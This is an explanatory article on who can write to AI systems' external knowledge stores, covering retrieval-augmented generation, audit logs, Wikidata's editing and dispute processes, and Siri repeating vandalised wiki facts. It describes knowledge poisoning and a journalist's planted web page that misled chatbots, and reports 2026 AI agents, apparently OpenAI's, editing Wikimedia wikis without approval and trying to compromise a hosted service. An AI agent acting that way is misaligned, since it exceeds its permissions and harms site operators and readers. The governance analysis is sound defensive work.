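# Who May Edit an AI System's External Knowledge Store, and How Edits Are Governed

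## External knowledge stores and the ways of writing to them

An external knowledge store is any collection of text, records or facts outside a model's weights that an AI system consults when it answers. The weights are the billions of numbers that training sets inside a language model, the kind of program that writes the replies of ChatGPT and similar assistants. A store can be a folder of company policies, an online encyclopedia, a database of facts, an official list of medical terms or an assistant's notes about its user. Because the store supplies much of the content of the answers, anyone who can write to it can change the answers without changing the model.

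Librarians, database managers and encyclopedia editors had to decide who could edit shared reference material long before language models existed. Their readers could usually look at the entry itself, but chatbot users often see only the answer, with no sign of the entry it was based on or who last changed it.

### Why models consult a store

A model's weights contain nothing from after its training cutoff. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* cites two models that are now old: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with data up to January 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with data up to June 2024. A model also lacks an organisation's private documents, which in that project were clinical trial consent forms.

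Outside text narrows both gaps, and the effect can be large. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions about German neurovascular guidelines. It got 20.0% right from its weights alone and 57.6% with access to the guideline text. The best model in the test reached 70.6%. Most wrong answers occurred because the search step failed to find the relevant passage. Newer models would do better with and without the text, but they too have a cutoff date and no access to private files.

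### From document to answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from a store and the language model uses them to write its answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their store was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they split into 21 million passages, or chunks, of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. They stored the embeddings in a vector index, which lets a computer quickly find the embeddings that best match a given one.

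A question goes through an encoder as well and comes out as a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. A high total counts as a sign that passage and question belong together. The system keeps the top few passages (five or ten, during training) and hands them to the model along with the question. In one version of the method, the probability of an answer y to a question x is then roughly

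p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top passages z. The factor p(z | x) measures how well a passage matches the question, and p(y | x, z) measures how likely the model is to give that answer with the passage in front of it. For someone who adds text to the store, both have to be high. The passage must come up for the question, and it must then lead the model to the answer the writer wants.

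Current systems follow much the same order. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim et al., 2026) describes one simplification, in which the passages typically go into a single prompt, one after another. Settings vary. *File search*, OpenAI's documentation for a developer search tool, gives a default of 800 tokens (words or parts of words) per passage, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours and embeddings of 256 numbers. The tool also rewrites the question, adds a keyword search and reranks the results. A specialist store can be quite small. The one in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* held 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, and in a store that size a single altered guideline may well be the only one on its subject.

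Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing the index changes the system's answers when the model stays the same, which bears directly on who may edit. They built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and listed 82 world leaders who had changed between the dates of the two indexes. They then asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. With the index that matched the year, the system answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the mismatched index, it answered 12% and 4% correctly. Lewis and colleagues called the store "human-writable" and counted this as an advantage. Editing the store does not fully control the answers, because the model's weights also contribute. On one set of questions, the system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

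### Graphs, vocabularies and memory

A store can be a knowledge graph instead of a set of documents. A knowledge graph holds facts as subject, relation and object, such as "Norway, capital, Oslo", an example from *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025). Facts in a graph are linked, as "Podcast, named after, iPod" is to "iPod, manufacturer, Apple", so changing one entry can affect every question whose answer depends on it.

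A controlled vocabulary is an official list of terms and their relations, which cataloguers and hospitals use to label records consistently. It contains little that a chatbot could quote, but it affects which records a search finds. When the editors of a vocabulary move a condition from one heading to another, a search under the old heading may no longer find records about that condition.

Agent memory consists of notes that an assistant saves in one session and reads in later ones. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group memory with document collections, databases and graphs, and observe that an attacker can steer the output through any of them without altering the model or the user's question. Of the 135 works in their survey, 42 mainly concern knowledge poisoning, which is the planting of false or manipulative content in a store, and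 only 4 mainly concern defences at the store.

### Editing a store and editing weights

Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes a fact in a model's weights as a pattern over billions of numbers, each of which also plays a part in thousands of unrelated facts. Because the fact is not stored in a single location, an engineer who wants to correct it has to train the model further or use a method that calculates a change to some of the numbers.

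Thede and colleagues tested how well this works at scale, using more than 500,000 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, between February and July 2024. Methods that alter a few weights at a time collapsed within the first few hundred updates. Retrieval from a store was almost always right on the updated facts, and right 78.64% of the time when the researchers reworded the question. Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because the store held the same question-and-answer pairs used in the test. Retrieval also took up to twice as long, and it barely helped with questions that needed two linked facts, since the search found both in only about 10% of cases. Singh's own tests are more favorable to weight editing. One method, ROME, lost every earlier edit by the 25th, but another, MEMIT, which was designed for mass editing, kept them all through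 the checkpoints he recorded.

Singh's system, INLAY, leaves the model frozen and stores each correction as a row in a separate table. The row holds an embedding of the question and the words of the answer. When a user's question is close enough to a stored one, the software raises the scores of the stored words so that the model produces them. In RAG, by contrast, the model reads a passage and writes its own answer. Plain retrieval beat INLAY on a test of whether answers reflect the consequences of an edit, but INLAY is about as simple as an external store can be. Adding a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds. Deleting the row removes the edit and leaves no trace in the weights, whereas no one yet has a reliable way to remove a fact that training put there.

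Singh concludes that the property that makes deletion easy also makes tampering easy. A weight update needs training equipment and usually leaves an audit trail, while a write to the table is fast and easy to hide unless someone has set up logging. He recommends the same access controls for the store as for the weights.

His point about deletion holds for a single table, but most deployed systems keep more than one copy of their data. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists places where a deleted memory can survive, including conversation logs, summaries, vector indexes and shared stores. Editing the original does not automatically update downstream copies, which are cached, indexed or exported versions that other systems read.

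### A clinic's chatbot, and everyone who can change its answers

*Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 studies. Nine used institutional resources and patient-education material. Four took place in real clinical settings. Only a few describe how anyone updates the external knowledge store.

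The chatbot answers from a shared folder of policies, and one file contains the sentence "Repeat prescriptions are ready after two working days." It also consults a drug list that a supplier updates every month, searches past messages from patients, reads web pages when the folder has no answer, and saves notes for later sessions.

The administrator has the most direct way to edit the store. She chooses which folders the system indexes and can add, replace or delete any file. She may have less control over the search than she thinks, though. In *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, researchers uploaded documents one by one to a custom chatbot but could not adjust the settings that OpenAI's software used to split, embed and match them.

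Staff who save files in the folder are also editing the chatbot, often without realizing it. For example, a receptionist might save a long draft titled "Proposals for next year" that includes the phrase "five working days" on its fourth page. Once the system has split the draft into passages, a search may return that number without the title that marked it as a proposal.

The drug list comes from an outside supplier. If the clinic imports each monthly file automatically, a wrong dose can reach patients before anyone at the clinic has seen it.

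Patients write to the store whenever the system keeps their messages, including mistaken ones, and searches them later. Developers choose this design for good reasons. The health chatbot in *Enhancing patient care with AI agents* draws on patients' reviews of hospitals, and in *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* a store of real doctor–patient dialogues made answers more accurate and easier to read.

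The author of a web page needs no connection with the clinic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* recounts how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his own site in 2026 that ranked him among the best hot-dog eaters in tech journalism, and how ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated it. This took about 20 minutes. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Futurism, and some chatbots noted that the page might be a joke until Germain added the words "this is not satire".

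Finally, the assistant itself can write to its memory. Lin and colleagues distinguish four ways in which text enters an assistant's memory: the user asks for it, the assistant summarises a conversation, the assistant records something it came across in its surroundings, or another assistant shares a memory with it. The last three can happen without anyone deciding to save anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that no widely used rule for what to keep takes authority and origin into account.

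### Permissions and records

Write permission is the granted right to add, change or delete entries in a store. The administrator and the receptionist hold it for the folder. Software can hold it too. OpenAI's *Vector Stores*, a reference for programmers, lists commands that create, modify or delete an entire store. The patient and the web author have no such permission, yet their words reach the model. Each has a write path, which is any route, intended or not, by which content enters or changes a store, and a clinic that reviews only its permissions will miss both paths.

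An audit log records who changed what, when and on whose authority. For the prescription file, an entry might give the date, the receptionist's account, the change from "two" to "five" and the manager who approved it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system kept logs, but staff could not trace the entries to the decisions they belonged to. A superseded policy had also stayed in the store, so the system kept running extra checks on customers who no longer needed them. An internal audit, rather than an attack or security test, revealed both problems.

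Version history is the set of earlier states of an entry, and a revert is an edit that restores one of them. If the clinic's folder keeps old versions, the administrator can quickly restore "two working days", but patients will go on reading "five" until the system indexes the file again. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in its design of an assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN. Experts would give each document a validity period and retire or mark it when a new procedure replaces it. The system would build its index from numbered snapshots and show operators the source document, version and time for every passage. How well the design would work in daily use is an open question.

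Provenance is the record of an entry's source, author and later changes. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several AI agents share, records who wrote and authorised each entry, what it derives from and which agents have read it. The list of readers would let the clinic find out who received the wrong waiting time. Patients benefit only if they can see some of this information, and *VersionRAG* (2025) recommends showing the source document and version of every retrieved passage. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain argues that a search engine leads people to the page, where they can see that the man praising himself may be biased, while a chatbot only sometimes gives a link.

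### Six questions for any store

Lin and colleagues propose five requirements for an assistant's memory: authorised writes, visible provenance, limits on who can retrieve an entry, the ability to roll back, and verified deletion. These also apply well to folders, graphs and vocabularies. They don't include a right of appeal, which matters when a store contains claims about people who cannot edit it. With a right of appeal added and reading left aside, governing a store means answering six questions.

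1. Who can write? The answer has to cover write paths as well as permissions, which at the clinic means all six writers.

2. Who checks an edit before it takes effect? *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) advises organisations to treat the right to add documents as a privileged role and to check before indexing. In a graph-based system, descriptions that the software has extracted from a rejected document can still reach the model after a filter has removed its passages. Approval can also wear thin. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, sends the reviewer the difference between old and new text, but its sample interface can start approving changes by itself after a run of consistent decisions.

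3. What does the system record? A bare timestamp on a file is much less use than the account, the old wording, the reason and the approver.

4. How does someone undo an edit? Restoring the file is one step, and finding the indexes, summaries and exports that still carry the wrong text is usually the longer one.

5. Who can appeal? A patient may dispute a note about herself, or the receptionist may believe that the administrator reverted a correct change. Each needs somebody to complain to, preferably someone other than the person who made the decision.

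6. Who can demand deletion? In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances. That right can collide with version history, because a revert to last month's snapshot may bring back a message that a patient has since had removed. Lin and colleagues therefore require that any rollback respect deletions made after the snapshot.

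## Wikidata: open editing, and how disputes are settled

Wikidata is a free knowledge graph written by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. Almost anyone can change it, most changes take effect at once, and nearly every change stays visible in a public history. The project opened in 2012 with 1.3 million euros from Google, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. One of its first uses was to store in one place the facts that hundreds of language editions of Wikipedia repeat. After an election in Brazil, for example, an editor can update one entry, and every article that draws on it shows the new president.

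Google's search engine and Amazon's Alexa use facts from Wikidata. According to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025), the German Wikimedia chapter has turned 30 million Wikidata entries into embeddings for language models to search.

*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wikidata has more than 100 million entries. In a typical month, about 24,000 registered editors, 20,000 anonymous editors and 100 bots (programs that make simple, repetitive edits) work on it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that 2% of registered editors made 95% of that group's edits, and that anonymous editors made about 0.5% of all human edits.

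### What an entry contains

An item is the entry for one thing, such as a person, a city or a disease. It has a permanent identifying number, and one label and one short description in each language. A property is a kind of relation or attribute, such as "date of birth". An item, a property and a value together make a statement, such as "Ada Lovelace, instance of, human".

Editors can attach qualifiers that narrow a statement, such as a start time and an end time on a statement about a political office. They can also attach references that name the statement's source.

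Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. New statements start at normal. Wikidata's guidance reserves "preferred" for the most current value or the one with the best support, such as the latest census figure in a list of populations. "Deprecated" is for a value that editors know to be wrong but keep on the page, partly so that nobody adds it again in good faith.

### One territory, two countries

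Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and most governments still regard it as part of Ukraine. Wikidata lets editors record both positions. An item for Crimea can hold two "country" statements, one with the value Ukraine and the other Russia, each with its own references. The Russian statement can also carry a start time of 2014 and a qualifier naming who disputes it. Anyone who opens the page sees both statements and the evidence for each.

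A program usually receives much less information. Developers get facts from Wikidata through its query service, a public server that runs queries written in a formal language. The short, common form of query returns only the values of the best-ranked statements, without their qualifiers or references. The result for "country of Crimea" therefore depends on how the statements are ranked.

| Ranks of the two statements | What the short query returns |
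|---|---|
| Both normal | Ukraine and Russia, in no guaranteed order |
| Ukraine preferred, Russia normal | Ukraine |
| Russia preferred, Ukraine normal | Russia |
| Both preferred | Ukraine and Russia, in no guaranteed order |
| Russia deprecated, Ukraine normal | Ukraine |

If both statements have the same rank and the program keeps only the first value, it reports whichever country the server happened to list first. If one is preferred, the program receives only that value, with no sign that another exists. An editor can therefore change the answer in every product that uses the short query by changing a rank, without adding or deleting any facts.

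Developers can see the dispute by running a longer query that returns all the statements with their ranks, qualifiers and references. However, a developer who needs only one country name for a map label has little reason to run it.

### Permission levels

Editing an item does not require an account. *Talking Wikidata* (Koutsiana, Reklos and colleagues, 2025) lists the further rights that registered editors can acquire. These are the main ones:

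| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Unregistered and new users | Create and edit items, and join discussions |
| Confirmed users | Edit lightly protected pages as well; the status comes automatically after 4 days and 50 edits, or an administrator grants it earlier |
| Property creators | Create new properties after a discussion |
| Rollbackers | Use a tool that quickly reverts vandalism |
| Administrators | Delete items, block accounts, protect pages, create properties, and grant several of the rights above |
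| Bureaucrats | Appoint and remove administrators, and grant bots their status |
| Suppressors | Hide revisions, usernames or parts of log entries, and see what is hidden |

The community elects administrators. Some employees of Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter that develops Wikidata, also have full administrator access for technical reasons. Editors called checkusers can see the otherwise private IP addresses of registered accounts, mainly to find people who use several accounts to pose as different editors.

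Suppression is the main exception to the public history. Private information about a living person may have to be removed from the old versions of a page as well as the current one, and an ordinary revert would leave the old versions open for anyone to read. Outsiders cannot inspect what has been suppressed, so they have to trust the few people who have the right to suppress it.

### Reverts and protected pages

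Nobody reviews an ordinary edit to an item before it takes effect. Automatic filters stop some obvious abuse, and volunteers later look through recent changes by new accounts. An editor who finds a bad change can revert it. The item's history records the revert like any other edit, with the account, the time and usually a comment, so another editor can undo the revert.

If that goes on, an administrator can protect the page. Light protection shuts out unregistered and new users, so it doesn't stop a dispute among experienced editors. Full protection lets only administrators edit. Either kind keeps the version that was there when the administrator acted, which can favour the side that edited last.

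Disputes of this sort are rare on Wikidata. Koutsiana and colleagues took a random 0.5% of all items, with about 11 million revisions, and sorted the revisions by type. Reverts made up 0.05%, undos 0.06% and restorations 0.02%. Removals made up 5%, but those include routine cleanup. They concluded that the edit history is a poor source for finding disagreement.

The low number could mean that editors agree or that few of them look at each other's work. The paper's other evidence points more to the second. It cites a 2021 Wikimedia study by Sáez Trumper and Pintscher in which 95% of items had only one editor. Only 0.02% of items had a talk page, where editors can raise problems with an entry, compared with 27% of Wikipedia articles. Most Wikidata entries therefore have a complete record of who wrote them but no sign that anyone else checked them.

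### What bots add, and how they get permission

Bots make 52% of all edits to Wikidata. According to a 2015 study that Koutsiana and colleagues cite, almost 60% of bot activity concerned statements, and 30% concerned labels, descriptions and aliases. Wikidata had 399 bots when *Talking Wikidata* came out, and most of them were idle in any given month.

A bot needs the community's approval. Its operator posts a request describing the task, usually makes a batch of trial edits, and answers questions. If the request succeeds, a bureaucrat gives the account bot status, which identifies it as a bot to other editors and lets patrollers filter its edits out of the list of recent changes. Since a bot can make thousands of edits unattended, the trial edits may be the only ones that a human reads closely.

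Some bots do maintenance. DeltaBot, the most active account in Wikidata's discussions, checks items proposed for deletion and posts a standard reply, for example that three other items still link to the item, but it doesn't take part in the debate.

Bots that copy facts in bulk carry more risk. A field in a Wikipedia table may mean one thing to the editors of that edition and something slightly different as a Wikidata property. A bot that copies the field a hundred thousand times repeats that change in meaning each time, and each resulting statement looks as reliable as one a person entered from a book. Koutsiana and colleagues count bot edits but do not measure how many are wrong, and the error rate would be hard to estimate from reverts because so few items have a second editor.

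### Proposing and deleting a property

Items are open to everyone, but creating properties is more tightly controlled because every statement uses one. Anyone proposing a property fills in a template on the Property proposal page with a rationale and examples of use. One editor proposed "number of penalty kicks scored" because people were recording ordinary goals and penalties from World Cup matches under the same property, which produced strange results. Other editors write "support" or "oppose", with or without a reason. If they agree, a property creator or administrator creates the property.

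Two or three votes are often enough to decide a proposal. The proposal page had hosted 10,009 discussions by November 2021, and Koutsiana and colleagues found that they averaged 8 posts and 5 editors each.

Deleting a property is much slower. The discussion period is nominally seven days, but by the time someone proposes a deletion, people have usually built things that depend on the property. In a November 2018 deletion debate, an editor warned that Hungarian Wikipedia used the property to label people's citizenship, and that its editors would need notice and a replacement. Another editor added that Swedish and French Wikipedia had the same problem. These communities may not have taken part in creating the property.

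An editor who loses a vote on creating a property can still propose deleting it. On 17 August 2020 an editor nominated a film-identifier property for deletion as redundant. Seven minutes later another editor replied that only the nominator and one other person had opposed its creation. That afternoon the editor who had requested the property complained that nobody had notified him, called the nomination baseless and said he would ask for it to be closed before the seven days were up.

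An editor who took no part in a discussion closes it, with or without a decision. Anyone who objects to the closure can say so and continue the discussion with whichever editors choose to take part. Koutsiana and colleagues could not establish how editors decide whether to close a stalled discussion or leave it open.

### What editors argue about

To study these disputes, Koutsiana and colleagues collected all 481,088 public discussion threads on Wikidata up to November 2021. They chose three pages with long threads and many participants: Property proposal, Properties for deletion, and Requests for comment, where editors discuss policy. They drew 23 threads at random from each. One researcher read the 69 threads, looking for opposing opinions and emotional language, and judged 21 to be controversial. Twelve of those were requests for comment, seven concerned deletions and two were property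 proposals.

The overall figure of 30% is a poor guide to how often Wikidata editors clash, because proposals make up more than nine-tenths of the threads on those three pages but only a third of the sample. Weighting each page by its size lowers the figure to about 11%.

Of the 21 controversial threads, 52% were about process, meaning how to do something, and 38% were about the task itself, such as whether to delete a particular property. The other two fitted neither type. Only 4 threads involved arguments about whether a fact was true, and 3 of those were also about how to organise the data.

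Process disputes that look trivial from outside can affect programs that use Wikidata. In 2013 editors discussed whether to add an end date to a statement when it could be worked out from another one. John F. Kennedy died in office, so his date of death seems to give the end of his presidency. But Kim Il-sung died on 8 July 1994 and still holds the title of Eternal President of North Korea. A program that fills in missing end dates from dates of death would wrongly record that he lost the title in 1994. Whether programs have to infer end dates depends on the rule editors follow.

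Disputes about sources are closer to what most people would call an argument over facts. In one request for comment, editors debated whether Find a Grave, a website of burial records contributed by volunteers, was a good enough reference for a date of death. The discussion lasted six months, with 73 posts from 17 editors, and some exchanges turned sharp before it closed with a consensus.

Thirteen of the 21 controversial threads, or 62%, ended without consensus, compared with 38% of the other 48. Some had been inactive for months before an administrator closed them. With only 21 threads, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and a second reader might have sorted the threads differently. Still, threads often ended without a decision. If nobody agrees to change a property or a rule, the existing one stays, and so do all the statements that depend on it.

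Participants in these arguments most often used counterexamples, which made up 33% of the coded contributions and were often similar cases or existing policies. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they don't know the precedents. The tone was mild, though. Nearly a third of the controversial threads contained some personal conflict, but it involved two people and lasted two to four posts while the others kept discussing the subject.

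### Who drops out

A quarter of the participants in the controversial threads made one or two reasoned posts and then left the discussion, though not necessarily Wikidata. Koutsiana and colleagues call them "loners" and suspect that their leaving is one reason so many threads end undecided. Nearly half of the participants were "rebels", who had strong opinions and kept arguing for them, so they were the most likely to still be there at the end.

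*Talking Wikidata* has better evidence on editors leaving the project itself. It covers nearly 1.4 million posts up to February 2023 and about 22,000 registered editors who had written at least one. The researchers counted editors as inactive after 23 months without an edit, and 33% were inactive by this measure. A quarter of the registered editors had never shared a thread with anyone else, which the researchers treat as never getting a reply. Of these, 47% were inactive, compared with 32% of editors who had received a reply.

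The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that going unanswered makes people leave. Someone who tries Wikidata for an afternoon, posts one question and loses interest has few chances to get an answer and would count as a dropout anyway. In the same study, the age of an account was the best single predictor of whether its owner was still active.

They also trained a model to predict which posts on item talk pages would receive an answer. About 56% did not, so always predicting no answer would be right 56% of the time. Using facts about the author, such as experience and permission level, raised accuracy only to 59%, while using the text of the post gave about 70%. A senior editor's question seems to have had little better chance of an answer than a beginner's, and anyone who reports an error on a talk page has roughly even odds of getting no reply.

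### What a single fact leaves out

Some media scholars argue that Wikidata's format hides disputes. A Wikipedia article can explain who claims a territory and why, but Wikidata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so a search engine can show the fact without its reference, its qualifiers or the history of how editors arrived at it. Wikipedia's licence also requires reusers to credit the source, while Wikidata's waives all rights, so a company need not tell its customers where an answer came from.

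The same scholars point out that volunteers maintain the facts while large companies build products on them. An editor in a small language community may argue for weeks about a classification, and millions of people may then hear the result from a smart speaker without knowing it was disputed.

Wikidata does keep the dispute in the Crimea example. The dispute is lost when someone writes a short query, so a good part of the responsibility falls on the companies that reuse the data. But ranks and qualifiers can only be attached to statements, and some disputes are about what an item is.

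Tibet is one of these. English Wikipedia has one article on Tibet, the geographic region, and another on the Tibet Autonomous Region, the political unit. Other language editions divide the subject differently. Wikidata connects articles in different languages by attaching them to the same item, and each article can belong to only one item. An editor who attaches another edition's article on Tibet to the item for the region is asserting that the two articles have the same subject. If the other article is mainly about the political unit, or treats the two as one place, the assertion is partly wrong whichever item the editor chooses. Editors can't mark the assertion as disputed, as they could a statement, and readers see it as a link in a list of languages.

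An objection to that link would go to the item's talk page or to a page called Interwiki conflicts, which covers cases where two items seem to match one article. By November 2021 that page had 3,090 threads, averaging about two posts each. Two posts are enough to resolve an accidental duplicate, but they are little discussion for a dispute over Tibet's boundaries.

Labels raise a similar problem, because an item can have many aliases but only one label in each language. When editors opened a request for comment on gender-neutral French labels for occupations, they were deciding which form other programs would show by default.

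### The case for open editing

In return, open editing lets outsiders check all of this. If somebody changed the rank of a statement about Crimea last night, anyone can find the account, the time and the earlier rank without asking permission. They can revert the change, question it on the talk page or report the account. Someone who thinks a fact is wrong in a search company's own database can usually do little more than send the company feedback.

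Wikidata's public history also lets outsiders study it. Because anyone can download the changes, Thede and colleagues could build their test of knowledge editing from half a year of them, and Koutsiana and colleagues could count unresolved disputes. Hardly any company's internal knowledge base could be examined this way, and the unflattering numbers about Wikidata exist partly because it is open to examination.

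Openness makes it possible to find errors and trace them, but whether anybody looks depends mostly on how many people care about the subject. Most Wikidata items have only one editor, and almost none have a talk page. The argument for openness is therefore strongest for entries that many people care about, such as countries, politicians and major diseases, and weakest for the millions of obscure ones. A chatbot draws on both kinds without distinguishing them.

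### Unapproved edits by AI agents in 2026

The bot rules rely on bot operators to ask for permission. On 5 October 2026, Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said in a public statement that AI agents had edited the Foundation's wikis without their operator asking. The Foundation believes OpenAI operated the agents. The statement came after Deckelmann's team had read reports of similar behaviour on other websites.

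None of the edits were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), which quotes the statement at length. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, which are areas for practice edits. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considered these potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. The Foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

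Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports neither disclosure nor approval in this case. The software cannot distinguish a person's edit from an agent's, and since unregistered people may edit, an agent may not need credentials. The approval rule therefore works only for honest operators, and Wikipedia relies on volunteers to notice and revert edits from the rest.

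Wikidata was affected mainly by traffic. The agents crawled millions of pages, largely from Wikidata and the media collection Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata query service. The Foundation said this may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but did not say how much. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). A program that reached one of those servers could have received a false statement hours after an editor had reverted it.

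OpenAI did not answer Greig's questions, but it did reply to Reuters, whose story appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). The company said it appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings" and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, promised to share relevant information as the work went on. In the remarks Reuters published, the company neither confirmed nor disputed that the agents were its own.

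The Foundation used its open edit history to publish a list of the edits, but working out who was behind them was harder. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Deckelmann's concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". An edit history records an account or a network address, which may not identify the company whose model wrote the text. Deckelmann asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for nonprofit websites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them.

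## Siri's false answers: how a wiki edit reaches an assistant

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, used Wikipedia and Wikidata to answer questions years before chatbots did. Several times, a vandal's edit to one of those sites reached iPhone users through Siri. Both sites publish their edit histories, so reporters could usually find out who made the edit and how long it stood. It was harder to find out how long Siri kept repeating it, because Apple doesn't publish a history of its own copy of the data.

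### Stan Lee, July 2018

O'Connell (2018), in *Siri Is Telling People Stan Lee Died Yesterday*, reports that his son asked Siri on 2 July how old the Marvel Comics writer was. Siri answered that Lee had died that day, aged 95. O'Connell found no news reports of the death, but Siri gave the same answer the next morning. Some time after he published his article, Siri went back to saying that Lee was 95, and Lee lived until that November.

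Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced Siri's false answer to a Wikidata account, "&beer&love", which had added a date of death to Lee's item. Another editor reverted the change less than an hour later, according to File 770's *Pixel Scroll 7/4/18* (2018), and Wikidata reportedly banned the account, as it had before.

The edit lasted less than an hour, but Siri gave the same answer that evening and the next morning, so it must have been reading from a copy. File 770 incorrectly assumed that Siri was wrong only until the revert. Any Wikidata editor could remove the false date from the item, but only Apple could remove it from Siri. Apple declined to comment, so outsiders don't know whether its staff stepped in or a routine update fixed the problem.

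### The president's photograph, November 2018

On Thanksgiving Day 2018, three accounts kept replacing the photograph in Donald Trump's Wikipedia article with a picture of a penis, and other editors kept restoring it. An administrator called TheSandDoctor told iMore (*Apple swaps Siri to web results when Trump prank whacks Wikipedia*) that this went on for about two hours and five minutes. During that time, people who asked Siri who Trump was or how old he was could get the vandals' picture.

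Griffin (2018) points out in *Asking Siri for information about Donald Trump shows explicit image* that the article was already protected. Two of the three accounts were compromised, so the vandals had probably taken over accounts with enough standing to edit a lightly protected page. Wikimedia's stewards, volunteers with powers across all its sites, locked those two. Administrators blocked all three, hid the vandalised versions and restricted editing of the article to administrators until 24 November.

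Gizmodo's *Siri Pulls Up Image of an Actual Dick When Asked About Trump* (2018) reports that its reporters asked Siri about Trump's age several times that day and sometimes got the real photograph, sometimes the explicit one. We would expect this if Siri fetched the article more or less live, as TheSandDoctor believed. Lee's date of death, by contrast, seems to have come from a stored copy.

Apple changed Siri's answers without waiting for Wikipedia's editors to stop the bad edits. Siri switched to a list of web links and, for Trump's age, to a picture-free answer from Wolfram Alpha, a service that computes answers from its own data. Apple had fixed the result by Friday morning, according to a USA Today report that KHOU carried.

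### An answer that outlived its source

The third case lasted much longer. Krishna, in *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer*, reports that iPhone users who asked "What is an Indian?" had been getting a racist reply for about two months. The reply matched an edit that the account Thedarkoverlord123 had made to the Wikipedia article "Indian" on 8 June 2017. The account also changed the articles on Diwali and carbonara that day.

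Krishna doesn't give the time of the revert, but the link under Siri's answer led to a blank Wikipedia page. Wikipedia's volunteers had nothing left to correct, so only Apple could change the answer. Krishna asked the company how often it updated Siri's responses.

A correction can be much quicker. In January 2020 Siri called Israel's president "the president of the Zionist occupation state" after someone edited his Wikipedia page, and JNS reports that Siri was giving the right answer again within the hour.

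### Why a revert leaves the copy alone

In 2022, Apple published *Saga* (Ilyas, Rekatsinas and colleagues), a paper describing how it builds its own knowledge graph. The paper lists Wikipedia and Wikidata among the sources, along with specialised ones for music, sport and other subjects. Siri may have worked differently in 2018, when the Stan Lee error occurred, but the design makes the problem easy to follow.

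When a source publishes a new version of its data, Saga compares it with the last version it took in, sorts the entries into added, deleted and updated, and puts only the differences into Apple's graph. If a vandal makes an edit and a volunteer reverts it between two versions, Saga finds no difference and the error never enters the graph. If the edit is live when a version is made, it enters as an ordinary update. The revert doesn't notify anyone who already holds a copy, and it reaches the graph only as another update in the next version.

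The wrong fact also spreads within the company. Saga builds search indexes and other derived versions from the central graph, and someone has to correct or rebuild each one.

Apple has two safeguards. Software flags facts that look like errors or vandalism and holds them until a person reviews them. If a false fact gets through, staff can block or edit it directly in the live indexes. Their correction also goes into the central graph as a separate source, because otherwise a later rebuild could bring the error back. But a block can also suppress a fact that later becomes true. If staff had blocked any date of death for Stan Lee in July 2018 and forgotten to lift the block, Siri would have failed to report his actual death four months later.

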